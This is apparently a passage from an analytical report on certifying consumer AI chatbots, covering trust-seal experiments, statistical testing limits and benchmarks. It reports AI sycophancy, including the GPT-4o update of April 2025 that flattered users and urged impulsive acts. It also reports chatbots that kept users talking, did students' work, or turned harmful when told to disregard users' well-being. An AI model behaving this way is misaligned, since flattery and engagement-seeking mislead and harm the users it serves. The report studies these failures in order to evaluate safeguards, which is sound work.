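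Several interviewees also wanted to know how often the AI was right, which the label didn't cover. Some worried that a label without this information could lead to blind trust. "Reliability" in the label's criteria includes keeping the service running, but a chatbot can be available all day and still give bad advice. In a survey of 302 Swiss residents for the same study, only 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI.

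People made similar mistakes with older web seals. Tausch and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Houston and Taylor of WebTrust, an accountants' seal that covered a website's business and security practices. Shoppers who saw the seal expected better products. Tausch and colleagues also cite later research in which users misread such seals and relied on them too heavily. Users who discover that a seal didn't mean what they thought may become sceptical of it, which would make even an accurate seal less useful.

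*In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that participants had the most trouble understanding seals for verification of an AI system, yet wanted verification most. This may be reasonable, since patients want a competent surgeon without knowing how to judge surgery. But a developer could advertise a "verified" chatbot to people who can't tell what the verification covered.

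A seal can make people feel that they understand a system better. Tausch and colleagues told some participants that mathematical methods had proved that the financial adviser worked correctly. They rated their understanding of the adviser at 3.30 out of 5, compared with 2.95 among participants who received no assurance. The researchers measured only how clear people thought their picture of the adviser was, so some may have gained confidence without learning much.

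OwnYourAI's *Explained or Certified*, a consultancy's summary of the research, describes an experiment in which 436 people used an AI system that recommended breakfasts. Participants saw an explanation of how the system worked, a seal, both or neither. On 11 factual questions about the system, people averaged 8.5 correct answers with the explanation, 8.75 with both and about 7.9 with neither. The seal alone made no difference to how well people thought they understood the system. A certifier that wants users to know what its seal covers may therefore have to print a short explanation beside it and persuade them to read it.

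### Whether seals and grades change what people buy

Restaurant hygiene grades are probably the most hopeful example. From 1998, restaurants in Los Angeles County had to display a card with an A, B or C from their latest inspection. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that inspection scores improved and that customers' spending became more sensitive to hygiene. Customers see the card at the door when they are choosing where to eat, and nearly everyone understands school grades.

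Jin and Leslie also reported a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food-borne illness. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader later disputed this. A large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the grades began, so admissions would have fallen anyway, and they fell similarly in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading. The grades may still have informed diners, but the evidence that they prevented illness is weak. One important difference from an app seal is that a restaurant with a C had to display it.

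Voluntary seals on shopping websites have increased sales. Özpolat, Gao, Jank and Viswanathan (2013), in a research note in *Information Systems Research*, analysed transactions at hundreds of online retailers and found that shoppers were more likely to complete a purchase when a site showed a third-party seal. The effect was larger for small retailers and first-time customers, as one would expect if shoppers used the seal as a substitute for experience. But the sales figures don't show whether the sites with seals treated their customers any better, and Edelman found that TRUSTe's members were worse than average.

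People also use the same label differently. Sébastien Houde's study of refrigerator purchases in the United States found that some buyers would pay far more for an Energy Star model than it would save them in electricity. Others paid attention to the electricity costs themselves, and a third group appeared to ignore both the label and the costs. The first group seems to use the label in place of more precise information. A parent who sees a seal on a chatbot might likewise rely on it and never read the crisis tests that someone else has published.

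### What happens to products without a seal

The models of Lizzeri and of Creane and colleagues both rely on buyers being suspicious of products without a seal. Real people's suspicion seems to depend on whether they can compare the product with one that has a seal.

Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people advertisements for invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Some advertisements carried a traffic-light label, like those on European food packets, that rated the product's trustworthiness from low to high. A better rating increased people's trust in the product, their willingness to use it and the price they thought it was worth. People rated products without a label about the same as those with a middling one. Pfeuffer found the same pattern in an earlier experiment with a label for data security and privacy,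 in which participants rated the unlabelled products before seeing any label. People therefore seem to assume that an unlabelled product is moderately trustworthy, which gives developers little reason to seek a label for a product that would get a low rating.

But seeing a labelled product may lower people's opinion of unlabelled ones. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, which found that people trusted unlabelled AI systems less and were less willing to use them after encountering one with a certification label.

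Certification had a similar effect on real sellers on Airbnb. *When Certification Backfires* examines Airbnb Plus, a programme in which the company certified some homes after checking their quality. The programme began in Los Angeles while San Diego still had none, so the researchers compared how the revenues of uncertified homes changed in the two cities. Uncertified homes in Los Angeles lost revenue, but they lost less where guests had other signs of quality or where they were harder to compare with certified ones.

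If that loss came from guests leaving poor homes for good ones, the certification worked. But if a good home was uncertified only because its owner hadn't joined, the owner lost money and guests may have missed a good stay. Most sound apps won't have an AI seal in its early years, so a user who becomes much more suspicious of unsealed apps during that time is overreacting.

### Experiments in which AI seals raised trust

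The Swiss survey produced an early and encouraging result. Each of the 302 participants chose one AI system that makes important decisions, such as medical diagnoses or hiring, and one that makes minor ones, such as music recommendations. They rated their trust in each from 0 to 100. They then read about the Digital Trust Label, answered questions about it and rated the systems again, imagining that both had earned the label.

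Trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for the important decisions and from 66.7 to 73.3 for the minor ones. Willingness to use the systems also rose, by 8.4 points for the important decisions and 4.6 for the minor ones. Among people who chose the hiring system, which started with little support, willingness rose from 36 to 64. Overall, 81% said they would rather use AI with a label than without.

The result is hard to interpret because Scharowski and colleagues had no comparison group that gave the ratings twice without hearing about a label. Participants had just answered several questions about how a label affects trust, so they could easily have guessed the purpose of the second set of ratings. They were also given only a description of a system, not one to use. The Swiss Digital Initiative, which owns the label, contributed 2,500 Swiss francs towards the cost of the sample, though the researchers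 report that they worked independently of it.

In their first study, De Almeida and colleagues avoided repeated ratings by assigning 128 people to see an AI system either with or without a certification label. The label increased trust and the intention to use the system. Most participants were young, two thirds lived in Germany, and the researchers recruited them through social media and direct messages, so they don't represent the public well. But recruitment affected both groups alike, so it can't easily explain the difference between them.

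In their second study, labels that listed principles of trustworthy AI worked better than a plain label. Such a list could help users who want to know what a certifier checked. It could also help a certifier that tests none of the principles it lists, because participants responded to the list without being able to check it. Trust rose mainly because participants judged the system more competent and reliable, and less because they felt warmer towards it.

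### Experiments in which they did not

Wischnewski and colleagues, however, found in a preregistered study that seals generally did not change participants' trust in an AI system. Trust did increase among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. The seal probably caused this increase, but people who trust certifiers may also be more trusting in other ways.

The result was clearer in the breakfast experiment, where trust averaged 3.86 with the seal and 3.89 without any assurance, according to OwnYourAI. The explanation didn't raise trust either, even though people learned from it. The researchers suggest this was because participants didn't know the new seal and had little reason to worry about a breakfast suggestion.

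Tausch and colleagues asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and being able to give any part of it to an adviser at an online bank. One group was offered an AI adviser called FinBot with no assurance about its quality. Two other groups were offered FinBot with either a TÜV certificate or a mathematical proof that it worked correctly. A fourth group was offered a certified human adviser.

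| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, TÜV certificate | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, mathematical proof | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

The differences in trust among the three AI groups are small enough to be chance. Based on the investments, Tausch and colleagues suggest that seals might influence what people do without changing what they say. That is possible, but their evidence is thin. Even if the proof had no effect, two groups of this size would differ by €4,300 or more, the gap between the first and third averages, about one time in four, because the amounts varied so much from person to person. The median for the proven adviser was €15,000 higher, but a test based on the ranking of the amounts found no significant difference either.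 The median for the adviser with a certificate, which is closest to a consumer seal, was the same as for the adviser with nothing.

The researchers then told half the participants that their adviser had made 10% a year for five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. They added that market conditions had played a part. Participants rated the adviser's dependability 4.91 out of 7 after the gain and 3.42 after the loss. A single result, partly due to luck, affected opinions far more than the certificate or the proof. Users of a companion app might let one comforting conversation outweigh a certifier's findings.

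### Why the results conflict

Who issues the seal explains part of the disagreement. People have no reason to trust an unfamiliar seal on a breakfast adviser, whereas the Swiss participants had just read about a real label and its criteria. In the survey, 49% wanted a government to award such labels, 37% a non-governmental organisation and only 5% a company. The interviewees also wanted auditors with no financial ties to the companies they assess, which rules out certifiers paid by applicants. Telling users who paid for a seal might therefore reduce its effect, perhaps rightly. But the issuer's reputation can't be the whole explanation, because TÜV's name didn't help FinBot.

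The wording may have affected the result. Participants read that FinBot's TÜV certificate meant it met certain standards for its work, followed by a warning that this didn't ensure it functioned correctly. A participant who read the warning and trusted FinBot no more than before had understood it well. Few commercial seals appear so close to a statement of their limits. APA Labs puts its disclaimer about effectiveness in its criteria, so users who see only the badge in an app store won't read it.

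Seals may also have less effect on people who already trust a system. Tausch and colleagues cite work by Adam and others on a "tipping point" in trust, above which a seal adds nothing because people are already satisfied. This fits the Swiss survey, where trust rose more for the systems that people had trusted less. It would also explain why web seals helped small retailers more than large ones. If so, a seal would raise trust most for unknown apps, including those that users have good reason to distrust.

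Stated opinions can also mislead. In a survey that Tausch and colleagues mention, around 71% of investors who had used automated advisers said that certification was very important to them in choosing one. Investors can easily say this, because cautious people are supposed to care about certification. Participants in the FinBot experiment had to name a sum, which is closer to a real decision, but the money was imaginary. The web-seal study observed real purchases and found an effect, so the weak laboratory results don't prove that a seal would fail to sell apps.

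Finally, most of these experiments lasted minutes. Someone who relies on a chatbot for months has time to forget its seal or to judge the chatbot by its answers.

### Persuading users and informing them

Suppose all the encouraging results are right and a seal raises trust in any app that carries it by 9 points, roughly as in the Swiss survey. That would help developers, but whether it helped users would depend on which apps carried the seal. The three rows below use the rates from the table in the first section.

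| Apps that carry the seal | Average rise in trust, all sound apps | Average rise in trust, all unsound apps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of sound, 20% of unsound | 7.2 points | 1.8 points |
| 50% of sound, 50% of unsound | 4.5 points | 4.5 points |
| 30% of sound, 60% of unsound | 2.7 points | 5.4 points |

In the first market, the seal makes users trust the sound apps more. In the second, it raises trust in sound and unsound apps alike, so users are no better at choosing. In the third, it makes users trust the unsound apps more, and a more persuasive seal would do more harm. If people also trust unsealed apps less, as de Almeida and colleagues found, the benefit in the first market and the harm in the third are both greater.

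Higher trust therefore shows only that a seal persuades people. To show that it informs them, researchers would have to find that it raises trust, or preferably use, more for sound systems than for unsound ones. Most of the experiments couldn't test this because they didn't vary the systems' quality. Scharowski and colleagues used descriptions of AI, and Pfeuffer deliberately used products that didn't exist. Tausch and colleagues varied the investment result at random, so a FinBot with a mathematical proof was as likely to lose money as one without.

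Two experiments clearly varied the systems' actual quality. In Erlei and colleagues' simulated market, accuracy scores helped participants choose better systems. In the other experiment, 644 participants used an AI system to help identify bacterial infestation. *Certified But Imperfect*, another summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, reports that some systems in that experiment were reliable and others weren't, and that either kind could have a certificate.

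Before using the system, people with a certified one trusted it more than people with an uncertified one (3.53 compared with 3.19) and were less vigilant (3.67 compared with 3.87). They couldn't yet know whether their system worked, so an unreliable system with a certificate began with the same advantage as a reliable one. This is the clearest sign in the AI research that a seal can make people less vigilant when they shouldn't be.

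After people had used the system, its reliability mattered most, and the certificate no longer directly affected their trust or vigilance. An unreliable system disappointed people more if it had a certificate, and that disappointment reduced their trust. This could hurt a lenient certifier, since users who relied on its certificates would be annoyed when the certified systems failed. The FinBot experiment gives less support for this effect. Trust fell in every group after the loss, and the researchers couldn't establish that it fell further for advisers with better assurance.

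Users could correct their first impression in the bacteria task because they could see how well the system performed. They mostly can't do this with a credence good, whose quality is hard to judge even after use. A person whose companion app sells their conversations doesn't see it happen, so the extra trust from the seal may last as long as they use the app.

The bacteria experiment also had a more favourable result. When the system was unreliable, people were more likely to follow its correct advice if it was certified. Distrust of a faulty system can make people ignore it even when it is right, and the certificate apparently reduced this. But people also need to reject the system's wrong advice, and lower vigilance is unlikely to help with that. With a mental-health chatbot, following one piece of bad advice could do more harm than ignoring several pieces of good advice.

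OwnYourAI also summarises interviews with 15 experts and 15 lay people about AI certification. Both groups thought that high-risk systems should be tested in real-world use and re-checked often. For medical AI, the experts wanted certifiers to assess how well the doctor and the system perform together. Assessing the user and the system together would also suit consumer apps, because a seal could affect how carefully people use a chatbot and therefore how safe it is for them.

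An app store could test more directly whether a seal informs users. It would show the seal to a random half of its visitors, then have a tester independent of the certifier assess the apps that each half installed. Suppose 80% of the people who couldn't see the seal ended up with a sound app. If 88% of those who could see it did, the seal informed them. If the figure was 80% for both groups but the people who saw the seal installed twice as many apps, the seal only helped sell apps. If the certifier assessed the apps itself, the test would only show how many of the installed apps had seals.

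### Warnings about chatbots that flatter

A label might also make people more careful while they use a chatbot. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested this with warnings about sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. Legislators have proposed labels on social chatbots, partly to protect minors.

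The researchers had 2,610 people discuss a quarrel or awkward situation from their own lives with a chatbot, which had instructions to treat whatever they had done as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label. The others saw a banner above the conversation. The simplest version said only that the chatbot was AI, another also warned "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the strongest added that this harms relationships and well-being. Every participant used the same flattering chatbot, so the warning was true.

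Telling people only that the chatbot was AI had no measurable effect. The two warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less, think it less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. The largest of these effects was 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the middle of the unwarned group to about the 43rd percentile. But people who saw a warning were about as sure that they had been in the right, and about as willing to apologise or make amends, as people who didn't see one.

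The paper's title slightly overstates its results. The warnings reduced people's belief that they were right by 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations, a little less than the smallest change in opinion, and both estimates have wide uncertainty. Before the experiment, the researchers set 0.15 as the smallest effect they would care about. Their results for people's belief that they were right can't rule out an effect of that size, although they can rule out a large one. The evidence suggests that these warnings do little to protect people from flattery, but it is weaker evidence that they do nothing.

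Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, a feeling the warnings did not reduce. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters others but doubt that it is flattering them. Either explanation would apply to someone who reads a seal's disclaimer and then talks to a companion app every evening.

The warnings did make people less inclined to return to the chatbot, which suggests that labels might have more effect when people are choosing an app than during a conversation. A seal on the download page reaches people while they are choosing. Once they have installed the app, the certifier protects them mainly through the changes it required the developer to make.

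## Can a test result for an AI app stay true?

A change that a certifier required protects users only while it stays in the app, and the developer can remove it in a later update. Household appliances don't have this problem. When Underwriters Laboratories tests a toaster, it can expect the ones people buy to have the same wiring ten years later.

The comparison with appliances works fairly well for some qualities of an app, but a chatbot's conversations are much harder to certify. Whether an app encrypts stored messages, for example, depends on a particular piece of software, so a certifier can inspect that software once and rely on the result until the developer changes it.

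### Four differences between a chatbot and a toaster

A chatbot can change after it is tested, because its developer can replace it for every user at once under the same name. Redesigning a toaster, by contrast, doesn't change the ones already sold. Duffy reports in *Child safety lab launching ‘independent crash testing’ for AI tools* that AI models are often updated weekly or monthly, which may bring new risks.

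A chatbot's replies to the same message also vary, because it normally chooses its words partly at random. A tester who types a desperate message twice may get a hotline number the first time and a cheerful platitude the second.

Whether a chatbot causes harm depends on who is using it and how long they talk. Advice on skipping meals that suits a healthy adult could be dangerous for a teenager with an eating disorder, whereas a toaster that is safe in one kitchen is safe in most others. Some failures appear only after several exchanges. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a test in which a chatbot first offered a balanced way to think about a job offer, then told the simulated user to turn the job down when pressed for a definite answer.

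The company that sells an AI app often doesn't control the model behind it. A small developer may rent a model from a large laboratory and add its own instructions, and either company can change its part. In *Welche Zertifizierung ist hilfreich für Verbraucher*innen?*, a German white paper on voluntary AI certificates for consumers, Baeva, Brunner and colleagues (2023) recommend assessing the AI component, the whole product and the setting in which people use it. They point out that developers can't always foresee the risks that arise when these interact.

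### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. ChatGPT then had about 500 million active users, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. The update made the chatbot sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday the company could tell something was wrong. It changed the chatbot's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

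If a certifier had tested ChatGPT for flattery in March and again in June, both results could have been good, and the tests would have missed the days in between when it was too flattering. A seal granted on 23 April would have been out of date within two days.

An immediate re-test might not have helped. OpenAI had put the update through automated tests, safety checks, hands-on testing by its own experts and a trial with a small number of users. The automated test results generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the new version. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. Some of the experts said the chatbot's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because the trial users had reacted well. Users are poor judges of flattery, so their approval should have counted for less.

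OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but together made the model more prone to flattery. One change rewarded the model for replies that got a thumbs-up. If this explanation is right, a certifier that tested each change separately could have approved them all.

The company didn't announce the update prominently because it had expected the change to be fairly subtle. A certifier that relied on developers to report important changes might not have heard about it. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

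Easy updates also limited the damage. OpenAI replaced the faulty version for hundreds of millions of people within days, much faster than a manufacturer could replace that many faulty toasters.

### How many clean tests a seal would need

Suppose a chatbot fails in a share p of conversations, and a certifier runs n independent tests. The chance that all of them go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The certifier wants to know how high p could be without making a clean result very unlikely, and the usual convention is to stop where that chance falls to 5%:

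(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e raised to the power −pn, where e is about 2.718. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, pn must be about 3, which gives:

**p ≈ 3 ÷ n**

When an app passes all n tests, 3/n is the 95% upper bound on its failure rate. If the real rate were higher than that, the app would have less than a 5% chance of passing every test.

| Tests without a failure | Failure rate they rule out | Daily failures still possible among a million conversations |
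|---|---|---|
| 300 | Above 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | Above 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | Above 1 in a million | 1 |

To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000, a certifier therefore needs about 30,000 tests with no failures. A chatbot with a million conversations a day could pass and still fail in 100 of them. The real number might be much lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show that. If one of the 30,000 tests fails, the certifier can rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 6,300.

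The last column assumes that all million conversations are the kind the certifier tested. If the tests concern suicidal users and only one conversation in 1,000 involves such a user, the chatbot has 1,000 of these conversations a day. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would then mean one failure every ten days on average. Whether that is acceptable depends on the type of failure, since a clumsy reply is far less serious than encouraging someone to die.

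Appliance certifiers can approve a toaster model without testing thousands of units because engineers understand how cords and heating elements fail. A cord that withstands twice the normal current will withstand the normal current. Nobody has a comparable theory of how chatbots fail. A chatbot that responds well to an explicit suicide threat may still miss a vague hint, so a certifier has to test both.

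The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the certifier writes 300 scenarios and has a computer reword each one 100 times. If the chatbot treats every version of a scenario alike, the 30,000 conversations count as only 300 tests, and they rule out only failure rates above 1%. More realistically, the results for different versions of a scenario might be partly correlated. If the correlation is 0.1, a standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9. That leaves the equivalent of about 2,750 independent tests, which rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 900, instead of 1 in 10,000.

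Tests can also all miss the same problem, and no formula corrects for that. OpenAI's existing tests of GPT-4o didn't measure sycophancy, and running them a hundred times as often wouldn't have changed that.

### What HumaneBench and ImpactBench measure

Two recent sets of tests come close to what a consumer seal for chatbots would need. Building Humane Technology, a company founded in 2024 with a public-benefit purpose, developed one of them, HumaneBench, and hopes to turn it into a certification. *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?* (Rumage, 2025) describes how the company gave 15 models 800 scenarios, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight. The company judged the replies by eight principles, including respect for users' attention and support for healthy relationships. It tested each model with no special instructions, with instructions to follow the principles,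 and with instructions to disregard them.

All 15 models behaved acceptably on most criteria when they had no special instructions. When told to disregard people's interests, 10 of them became actively harmful, according to ForkLog. Only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 kept behaving acceptably. Newer models have since replaced these, but the result still matters for seals because the developer of a companion app writes the instructions for the model it rents. A model's good score is therefore weak evidence about an app whose developer instructs the model to keep lonely people talking. But few developers would openly tell a model to ignore users' well-being, so the test probably overstates how often real apps turn harmful.

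HumaneBench examines single replies. In *The measurement problem we can't ignore*, one of the benchmark's developers accepts that researchers need other methods to find out whether a chatbot fosters dependence over the course of a relationship.

Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, tested ten AI models in conversations of up to six exchanges. They drew 809 measures of behaviour from 26 sources, including HumaneBench. For each measure they wrote three situations, each with a teenage and an adult version, and ran all six on every model, producing 48,540 conversations. An AI model played the user and tried to provoke a failure, and another AI model judged the result.

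The chatbots showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of tests for helpful conduct, but avoided the undesired behaviour in only 53.1% of tests for harmful conduct. They did worst at supporting learning, where they avoided harmful behaviour only 16.3% of the time and often failed by doing students' work for them. In emotional conversations, they avoided inviting the user to keep talking in only 1.7% of tests. The tests deliberately put the chatbots under pressure, and the researchers warn against reading the results as failure rates in ordinary use.

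Although the total is large, there is little evidence about any one behaviour, because each model had only six conversations per measure. The 3/n shortcut is too rough for so small a number. Under the exact formula, six conversations without a failure would rule out only failure rates above 39%, even if the conversations were independent.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues allowed for this dependence by treating all the conversations about one measure as a group. Their margin of error for helpful behaviour was about 2.4 percentage points, compared with about 0.5 if the 27,600 conversations behind that figure had been independent. The conversations therefore gave as much information as about 1,400 independent ones.

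The project also publishes an "AI Nutrition Label", a one-page summary that grades each model on the harmful behaviours it avoids and the helpful ones it promotes. Readers can compare two models and trace a grade back to the conversations. This is more informative than a pass-or-fail badge, and developers can't keep a poor grade private. It would still be hard to choose an app with the label, because MIT Media Lab tested models, not finished products, and many users don't know which model their app runs on. The label could also mislead people about privacy. Models did well in that category, but the tests covered their replies, not what companies do with stored data.

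Experts can disagree about the verdicts too. An outside panel's majority view matched the AI judge's in 83.3% of the cases the panel reviewed, but on some measures the panel's members agreed with each other only slightly more than they would by chance. A certifier that tests for manipulation will have to choose a definition that some competent people reject.

### Certifying the app or the company

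If a test result goes out of date with every update, a certifier might do better to check how the company makes its updates. Baeva and colleagues distinguish three things a certifier can examine, each supporting a different claim. The sample wording in this table is invented.

| What the certifier examined | What the seal could truthfully claim | What a user still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The product | "Version 8.3 had no failures in 30,000 crisis tests" | How version 8.4 behaves |
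| The process behind this product | "The developer runs crisis tests before every update" | Whether the tests are good and what the results were |
| The whole organisation, for example under ISO/IEC 42001 | "The company has a system for managing AI risks" | How any particular app behaves |

A certificate for procedures lasts longer because a company changes its procedures less often than its models. It can also cover things that testers struggle to measure, such as whether a developer weighed privacy against the risk of discrimination. But it could have remained true throughout the GPT-4o episode, even though users were getting bad advice. OpenAI followed its review process, which allowed a release that some of its experts had doubts about. Its monitoring then found the problem within three days. An auditor could reasonably have praised both the tests and the monitoring.

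Baeva and colleagues recommend combining the approaches and consider product tests essential when AI is put to a critical use. A mental-health chatbot seems a clear example. Underwriters Laboratories did something similar for appliances. It tested a sample, then inspected the factory to check that later products matched it.

Sellers have a reason to blur these claims. TÜV Saarland, one of several German testing companies called TÜV, offers a seal called "Geprüfte KI-Anwendung", or "tested AI application". The name suggests a product test, but TÜV Saarland's *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* (2025) bases the seal's requirements on ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for company management, and on the EU's AI Act. In a leaflet for businesses, TÜV Saarland promises that the TÜV Saarland name strengthens their customers' trust. A customer who takes "tested application" to mean that someone tried hard to make the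 chatbot fail might be mistaken.

### Why German testers avoid a general AI seal

In *Even smart systems need to be controlled*, published after ChatGPT became popular, TÜV SÜD said systems that learn would need new testing and certification procedures. The TÜV companies sell certificates, so they have little reason to exaggerate the difficulty of certifying AI.

The TÜV companies' first joint programme for certifying AI starts regular operation in 2027, after trials with a software company, the police of Baden-Württemberg and a partner called CoPilot Pflege. In *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*, their trade association, TÜV-Verband, ties the certificate to a specific use. It argues that someone who relies on AI in a factory or for advice on nursing care has to know what the system can do under those conditions.

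The programme therefore has three certificates instead of one. *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm* (Hesse, 2026) describes "AI Core Check" as covering basic quality and safety for systems outside the high-risk category. For "AI Risk Coverage", inspectors review documents and visit sites to check how the provider limits the risks of a particular use. "AI Assurance" adds tests of selected properties, such as how the system copes with unexpected input. Hesse concludes that a certificate has to show what the testers examined and can't guarantee error-free AI. That is sensible, but the previous section gives reason to doubt that users will notice which of three English names appears beside a familiar logo.

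AI is easier to test when it has a specific use. Valve World Expo's *New TÜV SÜD Certification Mark for Low Risk AI* gives the example of factory robots that plan their routes, for which TÜV SÜD can write a test programme. TÜV AUSTRIA, which also works on AI in medicine and transport, calls for statistical tests on independent samples of data. A tester can collect a fair sample of X-rays or factory routes, but what people might say to a companion app is much harder to sample fairly, especially since the best source would be users' private conversations.

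People also use general products for purposes that nobody certified. Baeva and colleagues mention voice assistants that people could rely on to call for help in an emergency. They want separate certification for uses with different risks, although they recognise the expense. A general chatbot that someone uses for both recipes and grief would need several certificates, or one that clearly states its limits.

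### The case for testing every day

One reply is that chatbots are far cheaper to test than toasters. A computer can hold thousands of conversations overnight. If each test conversation cost 10 cents, an invented but plausible figure, 30,000 would cost $3,000. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues designed their system so that others can run a new model through the existing tests without rebuilding them. Papakonstantinou and colleagues likewise want certifiers to assess a product over its whole life.

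Daily tests would be particularly good at detecting sudden changes. Suppose a chatbot flatters users in 5% of test conversations, and a certifier runs 500 independent conversations a day. The certifier would expect flattery in about 25 of them, or 50 if an update doubled the rate. If it set an alarm to go off above 40, it would get a false alarm less than once a year on average and catch the doubling on the first day about nine times in ten. Detecting a large change in a common behaviour takes far fewer tests than ruling out a rare disaster. A certifier running such a test might well have noticed the GPT-4o update's sycophancy before the weekend.

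This answers much of the objection that chatbots change, but other difficulties remain. The alarm works only for problems that someone has thought to test for. Simulated users also differ from real ones, and six exchanges are much shorter than a six-month friendship with a companion app. Human testers can help. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a benchmark called mPACT, in which trained psychologists hold longer conversations with chatbots and include open and subtle signs of risk. But psychologists can't do this 30,000 times after every update. Mpathic, the company behind mPACT, also earns money by advising leading AI laboratories, so its tests raise the same question about fees as a seal does.

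AI judges' mistakes matter more as failures become rarer. If a judge wrongly fails one good conversation in 100, a run of 30,000 produces about 300 false alarms for people to check. If it misses half of the real failures, finding none in 30,000 conversations rules out only failure rates above 1 in 5,000. When Archiwaranguprok and colleagues ran their judge on the same conversations three times, it gave the same verdict every time in only 82.5% of cases.

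### A seal with a version number and an expiry date

A certifier could address many of these problems by narrowing its claim and giving it an expiry date. The seal might read: "Crisis handling, version 8.3. Tested 4 March 2027. Valid until 4 June 2027." The certifier would need to do some work to support each part.

The version number would have to identify more than the app. MIT Media Lab lists updates, standing instructions, memory, the interface and safeguards as things that can change a chatbot's behaviour, so the number should change when any of them does. A developer that rents its model would need a contract requiring the supplier to keep a fixed version available or give notice before changing it. Without such a contract, the certifier could honestly certify only what the developer controls, such as how it stores messages.

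The seal should expire soon, because one that lasted a year would have covered about five major versions of GPT-4o. Expiry should also be automatic. TRUSTe missed more than 1,000 annual reviews while its seals stayed on websites. If the certifier hosts the seal image on its own server and the image disappears on the expiry date, the developer loses the seal when a review is missed, and users don't see an old result.

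The certifier should re-test an app whenever its version changes, the daily tests raise an alarm or there is a cluster of serious complaints. Requiring developers to give notice of updates, as APA Labs does, is useful, but notice shouldn't be the only trigger, since developers can misjudge which updates matter. The certifier should run its daily tests through ordinary user accounts, so that it notices unannounced changes and the developer can't give it a version that behaves better than the one users get.

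Strict rules for suspending a seal after an app changes could discourage urgent repairs. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions late on a Sunday night to reduce harm, and a developer that would lose its seal for such a change might delay it. The certifier could leave the seal up for a week or two after a safety fix, marked as provisional, if quick automated tests show no new problem. If they do show one, it should suspend the seal at once.

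Small developers would find re-testing hardest to afford. Five full re-tests a year at $3,000 each would cost $15,000, whether an app has a million users or a thousand. Developers that rent the same model could share the cost of testing it, but each would still pay to test its own app, because a model's behaviour can depend heavily on the instructions it gets, as HumaneBench showed.

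## What app seals have checked, charged and rejected so far

Certifiers of consumer apps have so far done much less testing than that. They have been approving health apps and children's apps for more than a decade. Outsiders have re-tested apps approved under three schemes and found problems each time: a National Health Service library in England, a seal from the American company Happtique, and the children's privacy seals that US law recognises.

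### The NHS Health Apps Library

The National Health Service (NHS) opened its Health Apps Library in March 2013. Its reviewers were supposed to check that each app was clinically safe and complied with data protection law. They relied largely on developers for the privacy check, who had to declare any data their app sent and show that they had registered with the UK's privacy regulator.

*Unaddressed privacy risks in accredited health and wellness apps* (Huckvale and colleagues, 2015) tested 79 of the library's 88 apps. For six months, the researchers used the apps as patients might, entered made-up personal details and intercepted the data the apps sent over the internet.

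| What the apps did | Number |
|---|---|
| Sent information to an online service | 70 of 79 |
| Sent details that could identify the user | 35 of those 70 |
| Sent identifying details without encryption | 23 of those 35 |
| Sent identifying details and had no privacy policy | 7 of those 35 |
| Sent identifying and health details together, without encryption | 4 |

None of the apps encrypted the information they stored on the phone, although 42 of them kept personal or sensitive details there. Two apps connected to online services whose flaws gave outsiders access to users' information.

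No app sent data that its privacy policy promised not to send, but 38 of the 49 apps that had a policy and sent data left some of that data out of the policy. The library's checks also seem uneven. About 74% of the free apps had a privacy policy, compared with 43% of the paid ones, and Huckvale and colleagues couldn't see why a single accreditation process would produce that difference.

The most worrying finding for AI seals is that the faults were easy to detect. Checking whether an app encrypts a password is one of the simplest tests a certifier can run, and the researchers write that many of the problems took little technical knowledge to uncover. A certifier that misses an unencrypted password is unlikely to notice a chatbot that mishandles one crisis in a thousand.

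The study had no comparison group of unaccredited apps, so it can't show whether the library's apps were better or worse than others. Kit Huckvale told the BBC that the same results wouldn't have been surprising for health apps in general (*NHS-approved apps found 'leaking' ID data*). His comment suggests that accreditation made little difference to privacy, but it is only an impression.

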